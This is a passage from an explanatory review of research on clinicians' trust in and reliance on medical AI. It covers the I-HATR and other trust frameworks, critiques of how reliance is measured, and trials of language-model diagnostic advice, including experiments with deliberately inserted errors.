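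Schemmer and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between trust and reliance. They asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was 4.45 out of 7 without these explanations and 4.40 with them, but relative AI reliance rose from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, an increase that only just reached statistical significance.

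Scores on trust questionnaires correlate only modestly with reliance, as we should expect, because reliance also depends on workload and self-confidence. The questionnaires can still help a hospital learn why its doctors avoid a product, but the hospital can't use the answers to estimate how many wrong recommendations its doctors will follow.

Many studies blur this difference. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow a model's predictions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments whose researchers all claimed to measure appropriate reliance or its failures. Ten experiments defined it by whether people's final answers followed right advice and rejected wrong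 advice, and another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The clinician with the X-rays would have an overreliance rate of 70 percent by the first method and 50 percent by the second.

Benk and Sokol also object that both concepts presuppose a known right answer. A biopsy can usually show whether a mark on a mammogram was cancer, but no test can show which antidepressant a patient should have had, and even sepsis has more than one definition. In such cases, an apparent error of reliance may be a reasonable disagreement with whoever chose the reference answer.

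### What reliance measures miss

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have focused so much on trust, reliance and acceptance that they overlook what clinicians find useful. The paper makes four criticisms of the usual experiment, in which a clinician accepts or rejects a recommendation.

A measure with only two categories, followed or not followed, can't record that someone followed part of a recommendation. For example, a doctor might give the drug that the software suggests but halve the dose. The software may also be used differently in a hospital than in the experiment. A recommendation that appears after the doctor has entered her order may be superfluous, however good it is.

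The other two criticisms concern benefits that an experiment misses if it scores only the diagnosis. A diagnosis is often one step among several, so a wrong one might still lead a doctor to order a test that helps the patient. Clinicians also find their own uses for software, such as showing a patient an explanation or using it to justify a decision to colleagues.

The argument about useful mistakes needs evidence in each case, because additional tests can also harm people. But the general criticism is sound, and Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep these measures and make experiments more like clinical work. Reliance is a reasonable measure for software that suggests a category for each mammogram, since accepting or rejecting the category is close to what the radiologist does, but it is a poor measure for software that gathers a patient's old test results.

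### What a study has to record

To tell appropriate reliance from agreement or luck, researchers need at least the following for every case:

- the clinician's answer before she sees the advice, and how confident she is in it
- the advice and her final answer, including any part of the advice she changed
- the right answer, and how the researchers established it
- what she checked and how long she took
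- what she did next for the patient, such as ordering a test

Studies should also report clinicians' trust ratings separately from their behaviour. They should include the accuracy of the clinicians alone and the AI alone on the same cases, and the I-HATR framework of 2025 also recommends this kind of joint reporting. They should give the counts behind each ratio, because 300 out of 600 is a more precise estimate than 3 out of 6.

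Experiments that ask clinicians for an answer before showing them advice may underestimate overreliance in hospitals where the advice appears immediately. A clinician who has already studied an X-ray and committed to an answer may resist wrong advice better than one who sees the advice at once, as many do in practice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer first. Researchers can check for this underestimate by giving some clinicians the advice from the start and having others read the same cases without any. Comparing the two groups shows how much the advice changes the average result, but not which individual answers it changed.

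Results also depend on who takes part. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who might rely on advice about bird species very differently than a radiologist does on advice about a tumour. Most of the experiments also measured reliance over a single session. A hospital could learn more about its own staff by asking doctors, on a small random sample of cases each month, to record an answer before seeing the software's recommendation. This would show whether they were resisting fewer wrong recommendations as they got used to the software.

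## 2020 to 2026: frameworks that join computer science and human factors

Measuring a machine's accuracy and its users' reliance in one study takes skills from two fields that have mostly worked apart. Computer scientists test models and design methods for explaining the models' outputs, but seldom check how the explanations affect a doctor's decisions. Human factors researchers observe those decisions, but they often give doctors invented advice, as in several of the experiments on mammograms, X-rays and antidepressants, so their results may not apply to any real product.

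Since about 2020, several groups have proposed frameworks to connect computer science and human factors research. These frameworks are organised lists of things to consider and measure. They differ from a theory such as Lee's model of the pasteurisation operators, which predicted when people would switch a controller off.

In October 2025, Wong and colleagues proposed one of the most ambitious frameworks, I-HATR (Interdisciplinary Human-AI Trust Research), in their review of thirty years of research. They argue that work on explanations rarely includes the people who need them, citing a 2018 survey in which only about 5 percent of explainability studies had a human-centred evaluation. The survey predates nearly all the clinical experiments on explanations, so the share may be higher now.

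### What the review covered

Wong and colleagues searched four databases for peer-reviewed papers in English published between 1995 and June 2025, and followed citations to find more. Their search terms covered trust, explainable AI, human factors and healthcare. They wrote a narrative review, in which authors select studies to describe how a field developed. A systematic review, such as Goddard and colleagues' on automation bias, follows stricter rules so that other researchers can repeat the selection.

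They also counted papers by year. Most were about trust in automation until 2015, and the number about trust in AI grew quickly after 2017. In 2024, papers on AI outnumbered those on automation for the first time, 264 to 214. In 2025, up to the search in June, there were 206 on AI and 111 on automation, so AI's share of the combined total rose from 55 to 65 percent.

Research on automation may not have declined. If publication continued at the same rate for the rest of 2025, the year would total about 222 papers on automation, slightly more than in 2024, and about 412 on AI.

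Some of the shift may also be a change in terminology. A researcher studying software that marks tumours on mammograms would probably have called it automation in 2005 and AI in 2025, although the radiologist's problem is much the same. Wong and colleagues observe that researchers often conflate the two kinds of trust. They do not explain how they counted papers that discussed both, or whether the counts cover healthcare alone. The figures are good evidence that researchers now write more about "AI", but weaker evidence that they study different things.

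### The parts of I-HATR

Wong and colleagues drew I-HATR as a hub with two wings. The hub represents the user's situation and has five elements taken from other researchers: trustworthiness, risk, the user, the "sphere" and the "terrain". The sphere is the level at which trust occurs (individual, organisation or community), and the terrain is the surrounding context.

The computing wing concerns actual trustworthiness. It covers the data, the model, the method of explanation and the tests that developers run on all three. Besides accuracy and calibration, these tests can include:

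- robustness, or how well the model performs when its inputs change, for example because a hospital uses a different scanner
- fairness, or whether it works equally well for different groups of patients
- fidelity, or whether an explanation matches what the model actually did
- stability, or whether two nearly identical images produce nearly identical explanations.

The human side concerns perceived trustworthiness. It covers mental effort, emotions, trust ratings, decisions and the user's mental model, or their idea of how the software works. The label "perceived trustworthiness" is too narrow, because the list also includes actions, such as following a recommendation, and demands on the user, such as mental effort.

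On the human side, Wong and colleagues sort the influences on trust into three groups, following a 2023 meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues. User factors include knowledge, experience, culture and the general tendency to trust. System factors include accuracy, how the software communicates uncertainty, and the pattern of its errors, since people forgive random errors more readily than systematic ones. Context factors include the risk of the task, how the software was introduced, and whether colleagues trust it.

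Some properties of a system therefore appear in both wings. For example, the computing wing covers whether the software's stated probabilities are calibrated, and the human wing covers whether a radiologist notices and understands them.

Wong and colleagues also connect I-HATR to Mayer and colleagues' three grounds for trust. They match ability with validation and calibration, integrity with transparency, fairness and data management, and benevolence with human oversight, safety limits and a clear statement of intended use. The last match is loose, because a manufacturer might add all those safeguards only to comply with the law, not because it cares about patients. But researchers can check a product's safeguards much more easily than a company's motives.

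### Joint reporting for one chest X-ray tool

The most useful part of I-HATR is its rule that researchers report both wings for the same task. Suppose a hospital tests software that gives each chest X-ray a probability of pneumonia and a heat map. The researchers would measure both the software and the hospital's radiologists on the same X-rays, using the same version of the product.

| Part of I-HATR | Measure | What the researchers would record |
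|---|---|---|
| Computing wing | Calibration | How many X-rays with a stated probability of about 70 percent actually show pneumonia |
| Computing wing | Fidelity | Whether covering the highlighted area changes the software's score |
| Computing wing | Stability | Whether the heat map moves when the image is slightly brighter |
| Computing wing | Robustness | Accuracy on X-rays from other machines and hospitals |
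| Human wing | Trust | Radiologists' ratings on a tested questionnaire |
| Human wing | Reliance | How often they follow wrong advice and reject right advice |
| Human wing | Mental effort | A short questionnaire, or a physical measure such as eye movements |
| Context | Working conditions | The harm from a missed case, the time per X-ray, and who answers for the report |

Wong and colleagues also want studies to report the software's version, results for subsets of the data, and confidence intervals. The version matters because an update can make the results outdated.

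An invented example shows what separate reports can leave out. The software flags 200 X-rays as possible pneumonia, giving half a probability of 95 percent and half a probability of 51 percent. Both probabilities are correct, so 95 of the 100 patients in the first group and 51 of the 100 in the second have pneumonia. The radiologists accept about 80 percent of the flags in each group, whether or not the patient has pneumonia.

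| Stated probability | X-rays flagged | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without it | False flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| 51% | 100 | 51 | 49 | 39 |

A computer scientist could truthfully report that the software is perfectly calibrated, and a psychologist could report that radiologists accept 80 percent of its flags. Nobody could tell from these two results that 39 of the 43 false flags the radiologists accepted came from X-rays about which the software was almost completely unsure. Wong and colleagues warn that an unclear display can lead clinicians to treat pneumonia probabilities of 51 and 95 percent as much the same. The hospital should probably change the display before it asks for a more accurate model.

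Recording everything in the first table would be expensive, and some items are more useful than others. Wong and colleagues recommend including at least one physiological measure, such as eye tracking or heart rate. Heart rate would have added little in the X-ray example, which needed only the stated probability, the radiologist's decision and the right answer for each X-ray.

### Weaknesses in the review

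Wong and colleagues' case for joint reporting is stronger than their review. The first author screened the papers and a second author checked a sample, so the selection depended largely on one person's judgment. They did not formally assess the studies' risk of bias, and they do not report how many papers they included. They acknowledge that including only peer-reviewed papers in English favoured rich Western countries and probably increased publication bias.

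The inclusion rule is also odd for a history that starts in 1995. Each study had to involve at least one "AI-era element", such as explainability, communication of uncertainty, or reliance and disuse. Yet Parasuraman and Riley were already writing about disuse in 1997. If the first author applied the rule loosely, it excluded very little. If he applied it strictly, it could have excluded early experiments that varied only a machine's reliability. (The review also discusses selected classic papers.)

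Research on trust probably changed less between the automation and AI periods than Wong and colleagues suggest in their review. They describe research on automation as "mechanistic", with little attention to psychological mechanisms or differences between people. But Lee's 1992 model included each operator's self-confidence and personal bias towards manual control, Lee and See gave emotion a central role in 2004, and one of Hoff and Bashir's three layers of trust concerns stable differences between people.

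Several references do not fit the claims they accompany:

| Claim in the review | Reference given | Other references for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and clear displays tend to increase trust in aviation, nuclear power, defence and industrial control | A 1992 article on organisational culture and employee retention | Parasuraman and Riley; Lee and See |
| Heat maps let clinicians compare a model's evidence of diabetic eye disease with known findings, which helped to calibrate reliance | A 2023 review of malondialdehyde, a chemical marker of cell damage, in patients with that disease | None |
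| A small number of reviews focus on trust in medical AI | A review of gene therapy | Two relevant reviews |
| East Asian samples have about 30 percent less negative attitudes to robots than Western ones | A book chapter on repairing trust in public agencies | None |

Some of these look like mix-ups between authors with the same surname. J. E. Sheridan wrote the article on employee retention, but a different Sheridan co-wrote the 2000 paper on levels of automation. The text credits the heat map study to "Jiang et al. (2020)", but the reference is to a 2023 paper by a different team led by a Jiang. The intended papers may well support the claims.

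The review's most serious citation error is the wrong reference for its claim that heat maps helped to calibrate reliance. That claim needs good evidence, because heat maps gave clinicians little protection from a biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Without a relevant reference, readers can't check whether the study measured reliance at all. Similarly, the review's inverted-U curve doesn't appear in the paper it cites. Readers who want to use a particular finding from the review should check the original study first.

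I-HATR does not depend on any of these references, but the paper that proposes it does not test it. The paper calls it "design scaffolding rather than a prescriptive checklist" and does not claim that every technical measure has a human counterpart. Researchers could test I-HATR by giving some hospital staff a joint report on a product and others two separate reports, then comparing how well each group predicts the mistakes colleagues make with the product.

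### Who does the trusting

Li and colleagues (2024), a team of psychologists, reviewed research on trust in people, automation and AI. They grouped the influences on trust by whether they belong to the trustor (who trusts), the trustee (who is trusted) or the context in which the two interact. Alonso and colleagues (2025) proposed seven factors specific to healthcare: the AI's function, the type of result, the illness, the treatment, the professional's attitude, how the AI appears to users, and the context.

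The third framework comes from an international panel of 18 experts, who met for a three-day workshop in Lausanne in September 2022. They chose five examples of medical AI and analysed them in small groups. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) presents the framework, which has five themes: the environment, the actors, the "frame" (such as public fears or cultural values), the causes of trust and its effects.

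One of the panel's examples is software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and possibly abnormal. It writes the final report on the normal ones itself and sends the rest to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, its sensitivity was 99.8 percent and its specificity was 36.4 percent.

By these figures, if 4,000 of 10,000 X-rays were abnormal, the software would clear 2,184 of the 6,000 normal ones and, by mistake, eight of the abnormal ones. Radiologists would read the remaining 7,808. About one in 274 of the cleared X-rays would be abnormal.

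The radiologist never sees those eight patients' X-rays, so her trust in the software makes no difference to them. The hospital decided to rely on the software when it installed it. A framework that covers only the person at the screen would leave out the hospital's decision.

Li and colleagues concentrate on end users, including their age, personality and general tendency to trust. They think existing guidelines for trustworthy AI mostly address developers and neglect how users come to trust a system. Their focus on users suits software that advises a doctor, but it is harder to apply when the software completes the report on its own. I-HATR has a similar bias because its human wing mostly measures individuals, although its hub can also include organisations.

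Alonso and colleagues' account includes trust between doctors and patients, among professionals, and in healthcare institutions. They prefer the phrase "AI-mediated trust" because they think AI affects all these relationships. In the X-ray example, a family doctor who receives an automated report may be trusting the hospital that sent it, without knowing how the hospital produced it.

The panel goes furthest, since its answer depends on the example. When brain signals control a robotic brace that helps a stroke patient grasp objects, the patient is one of the main people who trust the brace. In another example, hospitals used American software to decide which patients should receive extra care. The software estimated patients' needs from the cost of their past care, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. It was part of a system with many institutions, and the panel concluded that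 theories about the trustworthiness of individuals were not enough to explain the case.

### What they trust, and how to test it

Li and colleagues emphasise that people often respond to machines as they would to other people. In research they describe, people applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices, and approved more of medical robots that seemed female or extroverted. Since neither trait makes a robot safer, a designer could raise trust without improving the machine, which is a good reason to measure perceived and actual trustworthiness together.

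Researchers could test this framework by varying one influence at a time and comparing what people say with what they choose. Li and colleagues recommend combining questionnaires with observed behaviour, such as decisions in economic games. But the framework, like Hoff and Bashir's three layers, mostly classifies influences. It would be hard to refute as a whole, because researchers could drop any factor that turned out not to matter and keep the rest.

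Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no intentions, but think people can still trust it in a different sense. They cite a proposal to base trust in technology on qualities similar to those that ground trust in people, with helpfulness replacing benevolence, functionality replacing competence, and reliability replacing integrity.

They plan to test their seven factors with vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary cases. In one, an AI system recommends major surgery for Lisa, who has a severe heart condition. Her healthcare team has reservations about using AI in the first version and is convinced of its accuracy and benefits in the second. Respondents will rate their confidence in using the system on a scale from "not at all trustworthy" to "extremely trustworthy".

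These vignettes have at least two problems. The question is about the respondent's confidence, but the answers describe the system, so the scale mixes trust with perceived trustworthiness. The vignettes also omit how often the system is right, so if people trust it more when the team supports it, researchers can't tell whether that trust is better calibrated or just higher.

Alonso and colleagues list details that amount to 32 either-or choices, such as a rare or common illness, plus four possible functions for the AI. These make more than 17 billion possible vignettes, too many to test, though some would make no sense, such as a mild illness that is also terminal. They accept that their vignettes change several things at once, and reply that real situations do too. This is a fair defence of realism, but it won't help them find out which factor caused a difference.

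The panel's minimal definition of trust is giving an AI system discretion over a task, which fits the X-ray software that reports without a doctor. The panel wants to promote such trust only where the system deserves it. Panel member Andrea Ferrario had co-written a similar definition in 2020, so the panel's agreement is not independent support for that definition.

The panel does not offer a way to test its five themes. Researchers could ask several teams to analyse the same product using the framework, then compare the results. If the teams disagreed about who was relying on the software, the themes would be too vague to guide a hospital.

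| Framework | Who trusts | What they trust | How researchers could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Mainly the clinician | An AI system performing a particular task | See whether joint reports help staff predict errors |
| Li and colleagues | End users in general | An AI system that users may treat like a person | Vary one influence and compare ratings with choices |
| Alonso and colleagues | Professionals, patients and institutions | The AI system and one another | Compare ratings of imaginary cases |
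| *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* | Depends on the case | A system with discretion over a task, and sometimes the institutions behind it | Compare separate analyses of one product |

### Agreement and conflict

All four groups reject the idea that more trust is always better, and all think trust depends on the setting as well as the machine. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the frameworks share sources. Wong and colleagues use Kaplan and colleagues' three categories, Li and colleagues use a very similar set, and Alonso and colleagues say they built on both earlier schemes. All three papers also draw on Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model.

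Researchers disagree about transparency. The panel thinks it supports trust, and Li and colleagues want more transparent AI systems. Alonso and colleagues leave transparency, control and security out of their trust-related constructs because trust involves accepting some uncertainty. Alonso and colleagues are right that a radiologist who can check everything hardly needs to trust the software, but she can rarely do that, and learning how the developers tested it may give her a good reason to trust the part she can't check.

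*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 empirical studies. Many reported that physicians wanted to know about a system's training data and how its makers had developed and tested it, but did not need an engineer's understanding of it. Two studies, however, found that information about the algorithm itself improved trust or the intention to use the system. These findings concern trust and stated preferences, so they are not evidence that transparency helps physicians reject wrong advice.

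The frameworks also differ on how far anyone can generalise across uses of AI. Li and colleagues deliberately treat all applications together. The panel considers "trust in medical AI" only a first approximation, because a brain-controlled brace and an X-ray program have different users, risks and settings. The panel's view fits better with Muir and Moray's 1996 experiments, in which distrust of one automatic component did not spread to independent ones. Alonso and colleagues add the testable hypothesis that people judge an AI system's abilities more separately than a doctor's. For example, a patient who trusts a doctor's diagnosis will usually trust the doctor's prognosis too, but might trust software for only one of them.

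The frameworks also differ in the problem they try to solve. The panel and Alonso and colleagues start from the belief that low trust is holding back the use of AI in healthcare. That may be true of some products, but hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model too readily, and a campaign to increase trust in it would have made matters worse. Wong and colleagues choose a better goal, appropriate reliance, which can require more trust or less.

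They also make the most unusual proposal, that AI systems should "trust" humans. For example, X-ray software could ask for a second signature when a radiologist's recent record suggests she often misses small tumours. This might prevent some errors, but it is a permissions rule and does not require the software to have an attitude towards her. It would also involve monitoring staff closely, so the hospital would have to decide who could see the records.

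### A shortage of shared definitions and clinical tests

The research behind these frameworks has no shared definition of trust. Only 15 of the 40 studies that Mertz and colleagues examined defined it explicitly, and no two used the same definition. Four studies found that men trusted medical AI more than women did, while another found no significant effect of gender on its use. This difference could come from the people, the software or what the researchers meant by trust, and a framework that lists gender as an influence does not show which.

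Trust needs to be studied alongside accuracy. Mertz and colleagues report that physicians in five studies trusted an AI system more when it matched their own clinical judgment. This is reasonable when the physician is usually right, but a system that always agreed with her would earn her trust and never correct a mistake. Reporting trust and accuracy together could reveal this problem, because researchers would know when the physician and the system were both wrong.

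None of the four papers reports a successful test of its framework in clinical use. Li and colleagues synthesised existing studies, and Alonso and colleagues say they are still validating their vignettes. The panel's findings are the agreed opinions of its members, who also wrote the paper. Sixteen of the 18 members listed a location in Europe, and only four had a background in medicine.

A clinical test would have to last longer than most research on trust. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that longitudinal studies rarely exceed six months, and recommend following real users for 12 to 24 months. They also cite a 2020 review that found 92 percent of samples in trust studies came from Western cultures, so a result from one country might not hold in another.

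Hospitals can still use parts of these frameworks before anyone has validated them. Before installing the partly automatic X-ray software, for example, a hospital could use the panel's themes to identify everyone who would depend on a report that no radiologist had checked. It could then follow I-HATR by testing the software and the radiologists on the same X-rays. Radiologists would also need to read a random sample of the cleared X-rays, or the hospital might never learn which patients the software had wrongly cleared. At the rate in the example, a sample of 274 would contain only about one such patient, so the hospital would need to check thousands to estimate the error rate with any precision.

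## 2023 to 2026: language models, overreliance and when to defer to the machine

A drug alert makes one claim, which a doctor can check by looking up a pair of drugs. A language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to answer almost any question in writing, can give her a page of advice about a patient. Suppose a man of 60 is short of breath. The model suggests heart failure, based on his swollen ankles and an abnormal blood test, and recommends an ultrasound of his heart. To check this, the doctor has to confirm both findings and decide whether they fit heart failure and whether the scan is the right next step. She could find every statement correct and still miss a blood clot in his lungs, because the model didn't mention one.

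Lyell and Coiera argued that people are more prone to automation bias when checking takes more effort, so we should expect more overreliance on this kind of advice than on an alert. A model can also write up a wrong diagnosis as smoothly as a right one, so the prose gives doctors little help in spotting errors. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, calls this a "fluency trap". The advice also depends on what the doctor types. If she leaves out that the man recently took a long flight, the model may be less likely to suggest a clot. Two doctors can therefore get different advice about the same patient from the same model, which makes it hard for either to learn how reliable the model is.

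### A strong model that barely helped physicians

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early trial, found little benefit from giving physicians a language model. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the others had only the references. Graders who did not know which physicians had used the model scored each physician's list of diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

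The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

The gap between 76 and 92 percent may partly reflect under-reliance, since some physicians may well have rejected good advice, but many may never have seen the answer that scored 92 percent. To test the model alone, the researchers refined a prompt over several attempts and gave the model the whole case. The physicians wrote their own questions, and nine of the 25 with access had used such a model at most once. The 92 percent is also uncertain because it comes from three runs on the same six cases. Each case came with the history, examination and test results already written up, so the model did not have to find out anything from a patient.

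### Deliberate errors and trained physicians

If lack of practice was part of the problem, training might help physicians use good advice and reject bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a summer 2025 trial in which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how 44 trained physicians in Pakistan responded to wrong advice. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

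Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each one. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
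| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but both groups had sound advice for three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each affected case. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

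Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so we can't tell whether wrong advice was worse than no advice. If these physicians would have scored 73 percent alone, correct advice raised one group's score by about 12 points, and the errors only cancelled that benefit for the other group. If they would have scored 80 percent alone, the flawed advice made the second group do worse than it would have without AI. The trial is good evidence that a 20-hour course does not fully protect physicians from a model's errors, but the course may still have helped them, since there was no untrained group for comparison.

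Zwaan, Rodman (also one of Goh's co-authors) and Shimizu replied that wrong advice from people misleads physicians too. Gaube and colleagues' experiment supports them, since labelling advice as human or AI made little difference to doctors' accuracy. To isolate automation bias, a trial would have to compare physicians given wrong advice by an AI with others given the same advice by a supposed colleague and others given none. The problem is still as serious, though, because a popular model can repeat one mistake to thousands of doctors, many more than the few who would ask a mistaken colleague.

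### Four zones for deciding who should defer

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also proposed a way to think about when clinicians should defer to AI. They define four zones by how accurate the AI is relative to the clinician and whether their errors are complementary, which means that each tends to be right where the other is wrong. For a hospital, the four combinations would suggest roughly these arrangements:

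| | Their errors mostly differ | Their errors mostly coincide |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician is more accurate | The clinician decides, with the AI as a second opinion | The AI adds little |
| The AI is more accurate | The AI's answer stands unless the clinician has strong evidence against it | The clinician's review adds little |

This is more useful than asking whether doctors trust AI too much, because deferring to the AI can be sensible in one zone and dangerous in another. But when the clinician and the AI make mistakes on different cases, combining their judgments helps only if someone can tell which of them is right. The clinician in the earlier example of 100 X-rays often couldn't tell, and did slightly worse with the AI's advice than the AI did alone.

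A hospital also can't look up which zone it is in. It would have to test its clinicians and the AI on the same cases, and repeat the test when the model changed. The zone may differ between patients too. A model could be better than a general practitioner at recognising a rare inherited disease but worse at judging whether a frail patient can cope at home.

### A traffic light for the model's advice

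One way to help physicians choose is to mark the advice most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the earlier trial, the physicians could consult recommendations for six cases, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors.

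One group saw the recommendations alone. The other group first learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, then saw each recommendation with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

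That is an encouraging result for such a cheap measure, but the 7.6 points cover all six cases together. The warnings may also have made physicians reject correct advice. Two invented outcomes would produce nearly the same average in the trial but have very different effects in a clinic where only one recommendation in ten is wrong:

| | Change when advice is wrong | Change when advice is right | Average if half is wrong | Average if a tenth is wrong |
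|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings affect only bad advice | +15 points | 0 | +7.5 | +1.5 |
| Warnings also put physicians off good advice | +25 points | −10 points | +7.5 | −6.5 |

In the second case, adopting the traffic light would make a hospital's doctors less accurate. Separate scores for right and wrong advice would show which case is closer to the truth.

The warnings also depend on the models that produce them. Three other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted, but they may be less likely to detect ChatGPT's own mistake if they were trained on similar text and have the same error. A green light would then appear beside a wrong answer and might make a physician more confident in it.

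### Reasons written by the model

Heat maps did little to protect clinicians from bad advice, but language models can generate written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. A second saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a third saw a list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, and a fourth saw a diagnosis with a step-by-step account of how GPT-4 reached it.

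Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains were 5.0 points with the single diagnosis and 2.5 points with the list, and either could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures for wrong advice give this only limited support:

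| Form of advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists who gave the model's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

Where two figures are given, the lower one is for cases in which the model's explanation was correct but its diagnosis was wrong. Radiologists repeated the model's mistakes about as often with detailed reasoning as with almost none. Part of the gain from detailed reasoning probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct, so the reasoning may also have persuaded radiologists to accept more good advice. Detailed reasoning is therefore useful, but a hospital shouldn't rely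 on it to catch the model's errors.

The results for the list are more worrying, because doctors often list alternative diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Radiologists who saw a list were more likely to follow the model's first diagnosis when it was wrong than those who saw other formats. This comparison is rough because the model made only four to seven errors in each format, and not always on the same cases.

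### Suggestions during a consultation

A family doctor may have to talk to a patient while suggestions appear on the screen, whereas a radiologist can study a written explanation at her own pace. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a test of such a system with 13 family doctors in Spain. The doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask.

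The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, at least one was correct in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. The doctors could not look anything up in either condition, so the gain over ordinary practice may be smaller. One author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The assistant also ran during the 120 unassisted consultations, with its suggestions hidden. This let the researchers estimate how many shared mistakes would have happened anyway, which Qazi's trials could not do. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations with the suggestion visible and 19 of 47 with it hidden. So perhaps seven in ten of the shared mistakes made with the suggestion visible would have happened anyway. The rest may reflect overreliance, but the sample was too small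 to rule out either chance or a large effect.

The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases and to reduce accuracy slightly on the easiest. However, Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the unassisted doctors in the same study had failed. If those doctors did badly on a case by chance, it would count as hard, and the assisted doctors would look better even if the assistant had no effect. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this result as a hypothesis for later studies.

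### Language models in working clinics

Trials with real patients can show whether these effects occur in ordinary care. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot without staff support, 28.7 percent shorter than the 4.41-minute average for patients who didn't use it.

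Tao and colleagues checked for automation bias by testing whether a statistical classifier could tell which of the specialists' notes were for patients who had used the chatbot. It did little better than guessing. They consider this compelling evidence that specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's content.

The result suggests that the chatbot caused no consistent change in the notes, but it is much weaker evidence about individual mistakes. A few copied errors among hundreds of notes would be very hard for a classifier to detect. And if a chatbot usually suggests what a specialist would have written anyway, her notes will look the same whether she thinks for herself or copies. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Their diagnoses agreed with the chatbot's in two thirds of the cases the researchers reviewed, and most of the remaining notes contained no diagnosis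 to compare.

A trial in Kenya found under-reliance instead. Clinical officers, who train for three years, provide much of the country's primary care. At 16 clinics run by Penda Health, an OpenAI model checked some officers' notes as they worked. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool, describes how it shows a green, yellow or red signal and interrupts only when it finds a possible error. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), an officer named Njeri says she would have missed a child's condition without the tool. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

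Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, compared 52 officers who had the tool with 51 who did not. Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result slightly favoured the tool, but this difference could be due to chance. Officers with the tool wrote better notes, and reviewers more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

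Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8 percent of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Yet officers followed only 19.5 percent in full, followed 57.3 percent in part and ignored 23.2 percent. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6 percent of cases. By contrast, reviewers in the earlier override studies of drug alerts usually agreed with doctors who dismissed a warning.

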